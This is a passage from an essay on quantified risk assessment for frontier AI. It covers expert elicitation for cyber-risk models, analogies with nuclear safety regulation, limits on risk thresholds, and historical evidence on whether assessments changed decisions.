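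The human experts disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom took part. They differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

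The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the nine scored between 0.08 and 0.8, averaging 0.38. If the group was roughly right, some experts were evidently much too sure of themselves or much too unsure, but the whole group could also have been wrong.

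In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The risk in the other eight scenarios could therefore be badly underestimated. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities.

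The method can handle the scams well because police and banks have records of fraud, the losses are in dollars, and the existing phishing scenario is similar. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for harms that build up gradually through society, such as disruption to employment. Their cyber models count only economic losses, even for a cyberattack that cuts off a hospital's power, so they don't help with the hiring tool.

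### Estimating what has never happened

The risk of catastrophe is harder to estimate. Experts on cybercrime can consult decades of incidents, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that experts on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never occurred. The lack of recent attacks shows that the risk without AI can't be very high, though it is much weaker evidence about the risk from a model that doesn't exist yet.

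ONR doesn't use numerical risk estimates for deliberate attacks on nuclear sites, because an "intelligent adversary" plans around the defences. Its inspectors instead consider the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and how bad the consequences would be. Much of the danger that AI companies' frameworks cover comes from such adversaries, so ONR is an awkward precedent for limiting AI misuse in the way it limits nuclear accidents. Numerical limits might suit accidents with AI better than terrorism that uses it.

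A model's structure can mislead even where data exist. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and warn that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. If two steps in an attack each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. But if both depend on the same skill, an attacker who manages one will manage the other, and the chance that both succeed could be as high as 50%. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked this way. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

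Their models also leave out how defenders would respond to better attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative that includes defences in a network of causes and effects, but its standard form can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence.

Comparing a model's predictions with past losses would help, but this is also difficult because sources disagree widely about how much damage attacks cause. It may get harder, because attacks without AI will become rare and researchers will lose their baseline.

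The cyber models are weakest on extreme events. Experts estimated an average and a range around it, and people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when making such estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these disasters separately and telling decision-makers the chance that losses exceed a given amount, which is the kind of information an FN curve gives.

The usual reply to these objections is that somebody will decide whether to release the model with or without an estimate, and that others can challenge an estimate once it is stated, as with California's dollar value for a life. For example, a critic who thinks the attacks in the ransomware table would succeed 6% of the time instead of 8% can calculate that the damage would be $108 million. This is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

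Scoring risks in broad bands is a possible compromise. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that sorts AI risks into ten levels, with bands that span orders of magnitude and a severity scale that runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The method requires less precision than a single number and, unlike most risk matrices, has a scale that extends high enough to cover a disaster.

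### Outside scorers and public limits

Companies or departments do most of the scoring in all these methods. Nuclear regulation differs from the others in that inspectors can reject the operator's analysis and a public body sets the limit. Jackson and colleagues want something similar for AI, with independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that keep the risk models up to date.

Public limits wouldn't remove every disagreement. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, point out that the Health and Safety Executive's document sets clear limits for individual risk but gives only guidance on risks to groups. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by severity, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but sets no maximum yearly probability, so its threshold can't be plotted as a limit on an FN curve.

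A common unit would also let a regulator or company set the same limit for different dangers. Koessler and colleagues argue that this would direct safety spending more consistently than capability thresholds alone. A common unit would work for deaths and perhaps for money. For discrimination, a company would have to put a price on a right or set a separate limit, such as a maximum difference in error rates between ethnic groups. A separate limit seems better, because a large enough profit could outweigh the price put on the right.

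### Whether assessments change decisions

American nuclear power has the longest record of scoring risk this way. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster from the chances of smaller failures. It indicated that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. A 1978 review judged that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the regulator distanced itself from parts of the study in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

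After the accident, the regulator took the method more seriously. In 1988 it asked every operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Most operators used probabilistic models, and many changed equipment or procedures because of what they found. Quantified assessment changed decisions, but only after a disaster had happened and a regulator had asked for the results.

The quality of a privacy assessment seems to depend on the people involved as well as the rules. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2008) compared two US departments that planned to use radio chips to identify travellers and had the same legal duty to assess the privacy risks of new technology. The Department of Homeland Security examined those risks much more thoroughly than the State Department. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this largely to its privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence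 and outside support. Two departments are a small sample, but the result fits the evidence from banks, which tended to have better results when their risk officers had more authority.

Assessments can also come too late. In 2018 Facebook published a human rights assessment it had commissioned on its role in Myanmar, and agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. By then the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country. Outsiders had assessed the right harm, but nobody had required Facebook to wait for an assessment before expanding there.
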